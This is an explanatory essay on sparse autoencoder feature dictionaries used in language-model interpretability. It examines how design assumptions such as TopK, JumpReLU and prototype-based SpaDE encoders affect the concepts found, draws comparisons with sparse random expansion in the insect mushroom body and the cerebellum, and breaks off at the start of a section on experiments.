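# Do structural priors in feature dictionaries change which concepts interpretability discovers?

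## What a feature dictionary is and where its assumptions enter

A feature dictionary is a set of directions that researchers use to describe what a neural network computes internally. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its inner workings as well as its outputs. A network that processes text produces long vectors of numbers. Researchers rewrite each vector as a sum of a few of the dictionary's many directions, look at which texts make a given direction appear, and name it accordingly, for example "French text" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Every method for building a dictionary makes assumptions, such as how many directions may appear at once, and researchers disagree about how far those assumptions determine which concepts they find.

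### Activations and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer for one input position, usually a single token (a word or part of one). In Gemma-2-2B, a small open Google model that interpretability researchers often use, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Most dictionary work uses activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

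Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features have to overlap with others, and measuring one feature picks up some interference from the features that overlap with it.

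A small example from the same survey shows why superposition works when few features are active at once. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the correct values exactly. But if all three features are active with equal strength, their contributions cancel to the zero vector, and no method can distinguish that state from one in which nothing is active.

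Superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two perpendicular features, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features are still perpendicular.

### The sparse model and the autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, one can write

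h ≈ Wx, with x sparse.

Here h is an activation with m numbers. W is the dictionary, a table with m rows and n columns, where n is larger than m and each column is one direction. The vector x is the code, which gives the strength of each direction, and nearly all its entries are zero. Neuroscientists first proposed this model, long before language models, to explain how brains represent images.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns W from a large sample of activations. It is a network with one hidden layer, and its standard form, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, has three parts:

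encoder: x = ReLU(Eh + b)

decoder: ĥ = Wx + c

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts E, W, b and c. The loss adds the squared reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty, called the L1 penalty, and the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. Training also holds each column of W to length one. Otherwise it could lower the penalty by shrinking x and scaling up W to match, without making x any sparser.

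Each hidden unit is called a latent. A row of E determines when it fires, and a column of W is the direction it adds. Many papers call latents "features", but the distinction matters because it is disputed whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the network. A concept is the meaning that a person or a language model assigns to a latent or a feature.

The best-known demonstration at scale is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent fired on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. However, about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never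 fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

### Why reconstruction does not settle the answer

Take a dictionary of three directions in two dimensions, each of length one:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

To have names for them, say that w₁ stands for "French", w₂ for "legal text" and w₃ for "Quebec contract". Now suppose the network produces the activation h = (0.6, 1.8). Then

h = 0.6 w₁ + 1.8 w₂

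and also

h = 1.0 w₂ + 1.0 w₃.

Both sums are exact and use two of the three latents. One describes a legal text with a little French in it, and the other describes an even mix of "legal text" and "Quebec contract". Reconstruction error is zero for both, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Choosing between the two exact sums requires another rule. The L1 penalty favors the sum with w₃, whose coefficients add up to 2.0 instead of 2.4. A rule that only counts active latents leaves a tie. Another exact answer, −0.75 w₁ + 2.25 w₃, is excluded only by the ban on negative strengths. If the rule allows only one latent, w₂ and w₃ fit equally well, each leaving a squared error of 0.36 at strength 1.8.

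The toy example exaggerates the ambiguity in one way. Any three directions in a plane satisfy some linear relation (here 0.6 w₁ + 0.8 w₂ − w₃ = 0), and adding a multiple of that relation turns one explanation into another. In thousands of dimensions, a small set of directions need not be related in this way, and there are proofs that sparse codes can be unique. But the example also leaves out a difficulty, because it takes W as given, while training has to find W. If French and legal text only ever occurred together, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8, a dictionary with only w₃ would fit as well as one with w₁ and w₂, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

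Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by keeping a separate direction for each activation. Such an SAE would be an uninformative lookup table.

### The common designs

Most SAE designs keep the linear decoder and change how the encoder enforces sparsity. The original design uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. Because the penalty grows with the size of each entry of x, training pushes feature strengths below their true values, even when a feature is clearly present.

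TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of x for each activation. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) criticizes this as rigid because simple and complicated tokens get the same number of latents. BatchTopK instead applies the limit across a whole batch, so activations use k latents on average but each can use more or fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes the value through unchanged if it exceeds that threshold. Researchers cannot set JumpReLU's sparsity level directly and have to tune a penalty until they reach the level they want.

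Matryoshka SAEs change the objective so that nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. The first group contains only a few latents, and each larger group includes the previous one, up to the full dictionary. This pushes the early latents towards general concepts, because the first group must reconstruct the activation without any specialist latents.

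*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that choosing a nonlinearity also means choosing an assumption about sparsity. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are each the exact solution to a small optimization problem, which is to stay as close as possible to the encoder's raw output while minimizing a particular sparsity penalty. Choosing one of these functions therefore also sets the penalty.

### Where the assumptions act

A structural prior is an assumption, built into a dictionary's form or training objective before training, that makes some decompositions easier to reach than others. It is useful to distinguish priors by where they act.

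The most familiar priors govern how many latents fire. TopK sets this number directly through k, while λ controls it indirectly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a wrong setting yields wrong features, although practitioners often treat the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. According to Shi and colleagues, latents tend to blend correlated features when too few fire, and degenerate mixtures can appear when too many do.

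Other priors fix the shape of the region in activation space where a latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these regions for the common designs. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits a concept that such a boundary can separate from everything else. A TopK latent fires only when its activation is among the k largest, and its region is a union of pyramids that meet at their tips. It suits concepts that differ in angle and that all need the same number of dimensions.

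A prior can also limit which coordinates a direction may use. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) draws a random mask before training and keeps it fixed. The mask lets each direction use only a few of the m coordinates, seven in the most compressed version. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so features there can point in any direction. A random mask on the residual stream therefore isn't based on any belief about the network, which makes it a clean test of how much an arbitrary constraint matters.

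Researchers can also restrict a dictionary's directions to a subspace of the activations. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) estimate which directions in an activation most affect the network's final layer, averaged over many texts, and project the activations onto those directions before training the dictionary. Their main setting for Gemma-2-2B keeps 1,536 of the 2,304 dimensions. They concede that the discarded part may carry meaning in some contexts. If it does, a dictionary trained on the projected activations cannot contain the discarded directions, however wide it is.

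Finally, priors can tie together the codes of neighbouring inputs. The standard SAE has no such prior, because its loss treats each token separately. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues, for example, pool and shuffle the activations from 2,048 sequences, so that each training batch mixes tokens from many contexts. Treating tokens separately is also an assumption. It makes no use of the continuity between tokens, although a text in French at one token is very probably still in French at the next. A designer can use this continuity by penalising codes that change abruptly from token to token.

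Matryoshka constrains how latents relate to one another, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these places. Shi and colleagues call its nesting a "researcher-imposed hierarchy prior".

### Three questions under one name

"Does the prior change what we find?" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them.

One reading of the question is whether the list of latents changes. It nearly always does, but this means little by itself, because a new random initialisation changes the list too. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's latents stay the same from one random seed to another. A comparison between two designs is informative only if the difference exceeds this seed baseline, which is how much two dictionaries of the same design differ when only the initialisation changes.

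The question can also be read as whether structural priors change the subject matter a dictionary covers. Two dictionaries may share few latents and still cover the same subject matter. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for "bank" that splits, in a wider dictionary, into "investment bank" and "river bank". The latents change, but they cover the same subject matter in finer detail. Barez and colleagues also suggest that broad clusters of meaning may vary less across seeds than single latents do.

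The question can also be whether conclusions about the network change. Suppose a researcher claims that a model tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural and uses this to choose the verb. Two dictionaries could carry that information in different latents and still support the claim. But different dictionaries could also lead to different conclusions. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that if two dictionaries differ, the same edit to a concept becomes two different edits to the network, with possibly different effects. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can read this from the activation" to "this account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to". Recovering the directions is the third level, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the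 others. For example, a feature's value can be readable even when the data do not determine the dictionary.

### The standard measures

Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves, as defined in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025). A score of 1 means the reconstruction is exact.

Cross-entropy recovered, or loss recovered, looks at the effect on the network. Cross-entropy measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. Researchers run the model normally, then with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, then with zeros in its place, and compute

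(loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.8 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and 11.0 when zeros replace them. The score is (11.0 − 3.8)/(11.0 − 3.0), or 0.90, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by more than a quarter. Zeros raise the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

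To compute the automated interpretability score, a language model reads examples of text on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. A judge model then uses the description to predict which new passages will make the latent fire, and the score is the judge's accuracy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times on one fixed SAE and obtained a mean of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. With that much variation, two single runs need to differ by about 0.016 before the gap can be distinguished from noise. A high score shows that the description predicts when the latent fires, but not whether the network uses the latent's direction.

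Cosine similarity compares two directions by dividing their inner product by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so even 0.5 is far from chance. To compare whole dictionaries, researchers either match each direction to the most similar one in the other dictionary or force a one-to-one matching, and the number of shared directions depends on which method they choose. Researchers also use cosine similarity to measure recovery, the share of known true features that a dictionary contains. They can do this only with artificial data in which someone planted the features, because nobody has a list of the true features for a real language model.

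Cosine similarity is therefore evidence about whether the list of latents changes, and the interpretability score is loose evidence about concepts. Explained variance and cross-entropy recovered measure reconstruction quality, which doesn't directly settle any of the three questions.

### Three positions

Hindupur and colleagues hold that a dictionary's design determines which concepts it can find, so switching designs can reveal new concepts or hide old ones. A second position is that the network has its own features and that good dictionaries converge on them, or would if their builders used methods with the uniqueness guarantees that Squires and Ravikumar call for. A third position, stated in the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), is that there is no privileged list of features to find. On this view a dictionary is, in the words of Barez and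 colleagues, "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features".

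## How brains use sparse random expansion, and how it differs from a learned dictionary

All three positions concern dictionaries that researchers train. Insect brains contain a similar but untrained structure, a wide layer of rarely active cells whose incoming connections are largely random and differ from one animal to the next. Neuroscientists have mapped this layer cell by cell in the fruit fly and altered parts of it in living flies, so they can test how much the wiring matters compared with what the animal learns.

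### The fly's mushroom body

The mushroom body is the part of an insect's brain that stores associations between smells and reward or punishment. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) traces how it receives and processes a smell. Most receptor neurons carry a single type of odour receptor, and all the neurons with the same type send their signals to the same relay station, or glomerulus. A fruit fly has 51 glomeruli, which act as separate channels, so an odour enters the brain as a pattern of activity across them. Projection neurons carry this pattern to about 2,000 Kenyon cells, roughly 40 for every channel. Neuroscientists call this an expansion layer, because a few channels feed many cells, which are sparsely active.

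Each Kenyon cell receives input from about six projection neurons (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020, *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*). A cell fires only if several of its inputs are active at once, and a single large neuron called APL inhibits the whole population. In one set of experiments that Parnas and colleagues cite, odours activated 59% of projection neurons on average but only 6% of Kenyon cells.

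A strict threshold is enough to turn a dense pattern of activity into one this sparse. As a rough calculation, suppose an odour activates 30 of 50 channels and each cell reads six channels at random. About 4% of cells will respond if all six of their inputs must be active, but about 22% will if five are enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the exact threshold, which may be one reason the fly also has inhibition that responds to total activity.

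Learning happens at the next stage, where the Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, some of which drive approach and others avoidance. If the fly receives a reward while smelling an odour, dopamine weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to the avoidance neurons, and the fly becomes more likely to approach that odour. Dopamine also reaches the inactive Kenyon cells, but their synapses don't change.

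What a fly learns about one odour carries over to other odours that activate the same cells. If two odours each activated a random 6% of the 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 120 cells, they would have about seven in common. If the fly learned directly from its projection neurons, with 59% of them active, more than half of the neurons that respond to one odour would also respond to the other. Consistent with this, when researchers remove APL's inhibition in living flies, more Kenyon cells respond to each odour and the flies are worse at learning to tell similar odours apart.

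### Why each cell reads so few inputs

If two Kenyon cells each draw 6 of 50 channels at random, the probability that they share none is

C(44, 6) / C(50, 6) = 7,059,052 / 15,890,700 ≈ 0.44,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They share exactly one channel 41% of the time, and three or more less than 2% of the time. With nearly 16 million possible sets of six, there is a good chance (about 88%) that no two of the 2,000 cells read the same set. If each cell read 16 channels instead, two cells would share about five on average, and only about one pair in 2,200 would share none.

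Cells that share inputs tend to fire together, and a cell that fires together with another adds little information. Suppose the channels vary independently with equal variance, and each cell adds up its inputs. Then the correlation between two cells, before any threshold, is the number of channels they share divided by the in-degree. On average, this equals the in-degree divided by the number of channels, which is 0.12 for 6 inputs out of 50, 0.32 for 16, and 1 for 50, when all cells are identical.

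An in-degree of one would be ideal by that measure, but a cell with one input only repeats an existing channel, and some distinctions require combinations of channels. Suppose the fly should approach an odour that activates channels A and B and another that activates C and D, but avoid the odours that activate A and C or B and D. An output neuron that reads the channels directly, with weights a, b, c and d, cannot learn this. Its responses to the first pair of odours sum to a + b + c + d, and so do its responses to the second pair, so no threshold can separate the pairs. Adding two cells solves the problem, one that fires only when A and B are both active and one that does the same for C and D.

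The cerebellum, a part of the vertebrate brain that helps control movement, has the same layout. Mossy fibres feed a much larger number of granule cells, each of which typically receives input from about four fibres. The granule cells then feed Purkinje cells, where learning takes place. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, modelled a small ball of this tissue with about 180 fibre endings and 480 granule cells. They assigned activity patterns to classes at random and measured how fast a simple classifier learned the classes from the granule cells or directly from the fibres.

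The granule cells helped most when each read between two and five inputs. If nearby fibres also tended to fire together, as they probably do in a real cerebellum, learning was up to eight times faster than from the fibres alone. But with 16 inputs per granule cell, the classifier learned more slowly than from the fibres alone. Sparsity could not explain this, because activity was on average about equally sparse with 4 inputs and with 16. But the densely connected cells were much more correlated because they shared so many inputs.

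Other theoretical work also supports a small number of inputs per cell. *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* (Billings, Piasini and colleagues, 2014) found that networks with few inputs per cell could encode their input sparsely, without losing information, over the widest range of input activity. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (2023) reports that a small number of inputs per cell was best for every task it considered, although the best share of active cells varied by task.

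Parnas and colleagues describe experiments in living flies in which Kenyon cells with extra inputs responded to more odours, and the flies became worse at telling similar odours apart. Kenyon cells seem to control their number of inputs themselves. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* (2020) reports that when experimenters change the ratio of projection neurons to Kenyon cells, the projection neurons grow more or fewer endings and the number of inputs per Kenyon cell hardly changes. This number still varies between flies. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* (2023) compares two mapped brains and finds that a major class of Kenyon cells has fewer input channels per cell in one of them.

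Granule cells that read every input can still respond differently if they weight those inputs differently. Cayco-Gajic and colleagues' argument against dense wiring, that such cells would all be identical, therefore holds only if the cells all weight their inputs in the same way. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* describes the performance of a sparsely connected network as approaching that of a fully connected one, so full connection is no handicap in that model. SAE latents have learned weights, both positive and negative, so cerebellar theory gives little reason to expect better latents from a mask that restricts each one to a few coordinates.

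### What the wiring makes easy to learn

In-degree is one property of the wiring. Another is which inputs the cells tend to read, and here there is a mathematical account, by Dorrell and Latham (2026), in *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*. In their model an odour is a vector x of channel activities, J is the table of connection strengths, and φ sets negative values to zero. The expansion layer's activity is φ(Jx), and an output neuron takes a weighted sum of it. Only the weights of that sum change with learning. The similarity of two odours x and x′ in the expansion layer is the kernel,

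k(x, x′) = φ(Jx) · φ(Jx′).

If cells were simply on or off, the kernel would count the cells that respond to both odours. Suppose the network has learned one thing, that odour x₁ has value z₁. For a new odour x it then predicts

z₁ · k(x₁, x) / k(x₁, x₁).

If 120 cells respond to the first odour and the new odour activates 60 of them, the network predicts half the first odour's value for the new one. If the new odour activates only seven of them, the prediction falls to about 6% of that value.

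When there are many training examples, the theory breaks the full assignment of values to odours into a sum of standard patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ, which is large if the pattern gives similar values to odours that the kernel treats as similar. The network learns a share λ/(λ + κ) of each pattern, where κ shrinks as examples accumulate. At κ = 0.1, it has learned 91% of a pattern with λ = 1 but only 50% of one with λ = 0.1. Once κ falls to 0.01, the shares are 99% and 91%. So the wiring mainly determines how many examples the network needs, and with enough of them it can learn nearly all of any pattern whose eigenvalue isn't zero.

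Dorrell and Latham then change the distribution of the cells' random connections. If cells connect more strongly to one channel, values that depend on that channel become easier to learn. If connections to two channels have a correlation of ρ, this has the same effect as stretching the input by √(1 + ρ) in the direction where both channels rise together, and shrinking it by √(1 − ρ) in the direction where one rises and the other falls. For ρ = 0.5, the factors are about 1.22 and 0.71. The network then generalises readily between odours that activate both channels, but needs more examples to distinguish odours that differ only in how they divide activity between the two. The formulas assume infinitely many cells and Gaussian connection strengths, but simulations with sparse connections and only the top 10% of cells active gave broadly the same result, at least with three input channels.

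If there were infinitely many cells, the kernel would depend only on the probabilities and not on the particular random draw. Two flies could then have no matching Kenyon cells and still find the same things easy to learn. With 2,000 cells this can hold only approximately, but there is some evidence for it. Parnas and colleagues report that the relative similarity of different pairs of odours, measured in Kenyon cell activity, is consistent across individual flies. In SAE terms, the random draw corresponds to the seed and the probabilities to the structural prior. In theory, then, changing the seed of a fixed random layer changes every unit but hardly affects what a reader can learn from them, while changing the prior changes both. Trained dictionaries may not behave the same way, since training changes the units after the draw.

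### Which odours the fly's wiring favours

For decades, most models connected Kenyon cells to their inputs uniformly at random. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body*, using electron microscope images of a whole fly brain. They traced 7,102 connection sites on 1,356 Kenyon cells back to the projection neurons that supplied them, then compared the result with 10,000 simulated networks in which each site was connected to a randomly chosen projection neuron ending. One group of projection neurons, nearly all of which respond to food odours, supplied 1,916 sites, compared with an average of about 1,422 in the random networks. These food-related inputs also converged on the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance.

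However, whether the food group's convergence exceeds chance depends on how chance is modelled. When Zheng and colleagues simulated networks in which each site could connect only to one of its five nearest endings, the food group received about 1,891 sites, and its excess convergence disappeared. Much of the structure therefore comes from anatomy, because the axons that carry food odours and the Kenyon cells that favour them grow in the same places. Detecting the structure also depends on sample size. An earlier study had traced about half the inputs of one Kenyon cell in each of 200 flies and found no such structure. When Zheng and colleagues cut their own data down to that size, they no longer found the food group either.

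They also simulated how well a fly with this wiring could tell odours apart. The observed network made more errors than one in which every channel was equally likely to reach every cell, but its performance recovered when all the activity came through the favoured channels. The bias towards food odours thus made other odours harder to distinguish, as one would expect if a limited number of cells has to cover all the combinations.

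Newer experiments look at activity and behaviour as well as wiring. A 2025 preprint, *Connectivity biases generate a learning hierarchy in the Drosophila mushroom body*, reports that some types of projection neuron connect to Kenyon cells up to 15 times as often as others. Flies formed robust memories of odours that activated more than 20% of their Kenyon cells and learned poorly about odours that activated fewer than 10%. This need not contradict the case for sparse activity, because learning that an odour predicts something is a different task from telling it apart from a similar odour. More active cells could help with the first task while hurting the second. The preprint also reports that flies fail to learn from one type of projection neuron, VL1, which activates many Kenyon cells despite having few connections, so broad activity is not sufficient for learning.

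Chan, Kalle Kossio and Tavosanis (2026), in *Biased connectivity shapes food odor categorization in the Drosophila mushroom body*, recorded from separate classes of Kenyon cells. In αβ cells, but not in γ cells, food odours produced activity patterns distinct from those of odours with other meanings for the fly. This closely matches the anatomy Zheng and colleagues had found, in which food inputs converge on αβ cells and a related class, with little convergence on γ cells. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the biased input accounted for most of the effect. *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (2025) instead describes food inputs as spread across the classes, with pheromone inputs converging on γ cells.

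Together these studies make a good case that biased wiring changes which categories stand out in the layer's activity. The evidence is weaker than it is for in-degree, which experimenters have changed in living flies. Dorrell and Latham note that their predictions can't yet be tested directly, because no method exists for altering which inputs tend to connect together.

### Different cells, similar outputs

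Since the random connections differ between flies, a Kenyon cell in one fly has no counterpart in another. Output neurons still respond similarly across individuals. Mittal, Gupta and colleagues recorded from an output neuron that can be identified in every locust (*Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses*, 2020). Across six animals and six odour stimuli, the neuron's responses in one animal had an average correlation of 0.66 with its responses in another.

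They then simulated pairs of flies with separately drawn connections. Individual Kenyon cells were almost uncorrelated between the two flies (0.06 on average), but the output neurons had a correlation of 0.98. The output neurons agreed without any learning because each one adds up input from about a thousand Kenyon cells, which averages out the random differences in wiring.

But the sum retains much less than the full identity of an odour. Mittal and colleagues created pairs of artificial odours by taking the response to one odour and shuffling which projection neuron had which activity. Both odours in a pair then activated the same number of projection neurons, equally strongly, but in different combinations. For these pairs, the agreement between flies vanished. The flies were alike in how strongly an odour drives the Kenyon cells as a whole. The locust recordings support this. On a scale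 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, pairs of odours at different concentrations scored 0.34, and pairs at the same concentration scored 0.17.

The same explanation accounts for an apparent conflict with earlier work. In a model of the mammalian smell cortex by Schaffer and colleagues, individuals agreed only if both had been trained on a common odour. Mittal and colleagues traced this mainly to a step that shifted each output neuron's weights to average zero. This largely cancelled the total, the one thing the individuals had in common. Without that step, untrained individuals also agreed.

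For dictionaries, this suggests that a conclusion based on a sum over many latents could hold after a change of dictionary even if no individual latent carries over. That would not show that the two dictionaries contain the same concepts, since the simulated flies' outputs agreed even though their cells did not.

### Learned codes in models of visual cortex

The mushroom body resembles an SAE in its shape, but the SAE's method comes from research on vision. In *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties*, Olshausen and Field (1996) trained a dictionary to reconstruct small patches of photographs of natural scenes from a few active directions. Each direction was itself a small picture, and most showed a short edge or bar at a particular position and angle. Neurons in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to similar patterns, known as their receptive fields. Principal component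 analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and has no preference for sparse codes, yields patterns that spread across the whole patch. Even in this early work, the assumption of sparsity strongly affected what the method found.

In *A Network That Uses Few Active Neurones to Code Visual Input Predicts the Diverse Shapes of Cortical Receptive Fields*, Rehn and Sommer (2007) asked whether the kind of sparsity matters too. Earlier models had used a soft rule that limits average activity, much as the L1 penalty does. The L1 penalty is the same for one unit at strength 2 as for two units at strength 1. Rehn and Sommer used a hard rule that limits the number of active units, as TopK does, so the two-unit code counts twice as much.

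The hard rule produced the familiar oriented edges but also a wider range of receptive field shapes, including small round blobs with no preferred angle. The distribution of shapes matched recordings from cats and monkeys, which the soft models had failed to do. This is a clear precedent for the claim that a structural prior changes which features a method finds, though a limited one, because oriented edges appeared under both rules. Rehn and Sommer could also compare their results with independent recordings of real receptive fields, which SAE researchers don't have. The match in shapes still does not prove that the cortex follows the hard rule.

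### How far the comparison with a sparse autoencoder goes

Delahunt and Kutz (2018) compared insect brains to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before anyone used SAEs to interpret language models. In *Putting a Bug in ML*, they simulated a moth's olfactory system and trained it to recognise handwritten digits from one to ten examples of each. They noted that the mushroom body looks like a sparse autoencoder but does not learn to reproduce its input.

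Because nothing in the mushroom body reconstructs the odour from the Kenyon cells, their code can lose information as long as the output neurons can still separate what is worth approaching from what isn't. The code can also be wasteful, since a typical odour reliably activates 5–10% of Kenyon cells, or 100 to 200 of them, to represent a pattern over only about 50 channels. An SAE, by contrast, is meant to describe an activation of thousands of numbers with far fewer active latents. Its loss also penalises every part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, whether or not anything later in the network depends on that part.

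The weights also differ in how much they change. As far as anyone knows, the connections into a fly's Kenyon cells change little on short timescales, so the fly keeps roughly the random connections it started with. An SAE also starts with random weights, but training changes every encoder row and decoder direction. Masked SAEs fall between the two, and a frozen random dictionary is closer still to the fly because its random directions never change.

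Another difference is that each of the fly's input channels corresponds to a type of receptor. Even the senses stay largely separate; Li and colleagues found that about 8% of Kenyon cells receive mostly visual input. A bias towards certain channels can therefore reflect a useful guess about the world, for example that food odours deserve finer distinctions. A random mask on the residual stream reflects no such guess, so the studies of biased wiring in flies are evidence about informed priors but provide little evidence about what an arbitrary mask will do.

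Finally, the two codes are used differently. An output neuron combines input from hundreds of Kenyon cells at once, and no single cell needs to represent anything on its own. Interpretability researchers usually examine latents one at a time, so it matters to them if a latent has no counterpart in another dictionary, while an output neuron would hardly be affected. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on all the latents together, is more like the output neuron.

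The fly's output neurons also receive feedback from reward and punishment. When the wiring groups together two odours with different consequences, this feedback can eventually train the neurons to separate them. Dorrell and Latham's theory describes how many more examples this takes. Standard SAE training has no such signal to show that a dictionary has grouped the wrong things together.

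## The view that a dictionary's design decides which concepts it can find

Without a signal that corrects bad groupings, what an SAE groups together depends on the data, the loss and the form of the encoder. Hindupur and colleagues argue that the encoder determines much of this before training begins. They use the encoder's formula to derive the region of activation space where a latent can fire, then infer which concepts a single latent can match. If they are right, two SAEs with the same sparsity and reconstruction error could give a researcher different accounts of the same network.

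### The encoder as a projection

Let v = Eh + b be the encoder's raw scores, before the nonlinearity turns them into the code x. Hindupur and colleagues show that the nonlinearity is usually a projection, which means that it replaces v with the nearest point in a fixed set S:

x = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

The designs differ in their sets:

ReLU: S = {π : every entry ≥ 0}

TopK: S = {π : every entry ≥ 0, and at most k entries are nonzero}

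For the scores v = (2, −1, 0.5), the nearest point without negative entries is (2, 0, 0.5), which is what ReLU returns. TopK with k = 1 can keep only one entry. Keeping the 2 leaves a squared distance of 1.25 and keeping the 0.5 leaves 5, so TopK returns (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines two projections by adding a ReLU, shifted by the threshold, to an on-off step whose height equals the threshold. Before scaling, the step is a projection onto the points whose entries are all 0 or 1.

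Classical sparse coding can pick any sparse code for each activation, but an SAE can only use codes its encoder can produce. SAE training therefore searches a smaller space of solutions, and the encoder's form determines which solutions are left out.

### The region where a latent can fire

A latent's receptive field is the set of activations on which it fires. A ReLU latent i fires when eᵢ · h + bᵢ > 0, where eᵢ is its row of E. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary, so the receptive field is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of it. JumpReLU's threshold shifts the boundary but keeps it flat.

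Whether a TopK latent fires depends on the other latents too. Leave out the bias b, as Hindupur and colleagues do for TopK, and consider a set M of k latents that includes latent i. These k latents have the highest scores if

(eₘ − e_q) · h ≥ 0 for every m in M and every q outside M.

Each of these k(n − k) inequalities describes a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Together they enclose a pyramid with its tip at the origin and no base, called a hyperpyramid in more than three dimensions. Latent i can fire as part of many sets M, so its receptive field is a union of such pyramids. Doubling h doubles every score without changing their order, so only the direction of h matters. Most real TopK encoders first subtract a learned centre from h, so the tips meet at that centre instead.

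For a latent to fire on a concept and nothing else, its receptive field must include all of the concept's activations and exclude all others. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can therefore match a concept only if it is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate its activations from the rest. A TopK latent can match a concept only if the concept has its own range of directions.

TopK also works best when all concepts have the same dimension. If a concept's activations vary in d independent directions, the dictionary needs about d active latents to reconstruct them, but TopK uses k for every activation. The reconstruction loses part of the concept if k is too small for d, and uses unnecessary latents if k is too large. ReLU and JumpReLU can vary the number of active latents from one activation to the next.

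There is some evidence that real networks break both conditions. Hindupur and colleagues cite studies that found a single direction for truth but a circle in two dimensions for the days of the week, and others that found features distinguished by length as well as direction.

### SpaDE

To fit both properties, Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder). Each latent has a prototype pᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and a raw score that falls with the squared distance from the activation to that point:

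vᵢ = −β‖h − pᵢ‖²

SpaDE projects these scores onto the set S of vectors π whose entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. This projection, sparsemax, subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the remaining entries add up to 1. Suppose three prototypes lie at squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3 from h, and β = 1. The scores are −0.2, −0.5 and −3. Subtracting −0.85 from each gives 0.65, 0.35 and −2.15, so the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). If β = 4, only the nearest prototype stays active and the code is (1, 0, 0).

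In SpaDE, a latent fires when its prototype is among the nearest to the activation. The number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are about equally close, so SpaDE can use more latents for a high-dimensional concept. The region where a latent fires has flat faces but can enclose a concept on all sides, which a half-space cannot do. The loss also penalizes the distance between each active latent's prototype and the activation, which draws prototypes towards the data.

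### Experiments with planted clusters

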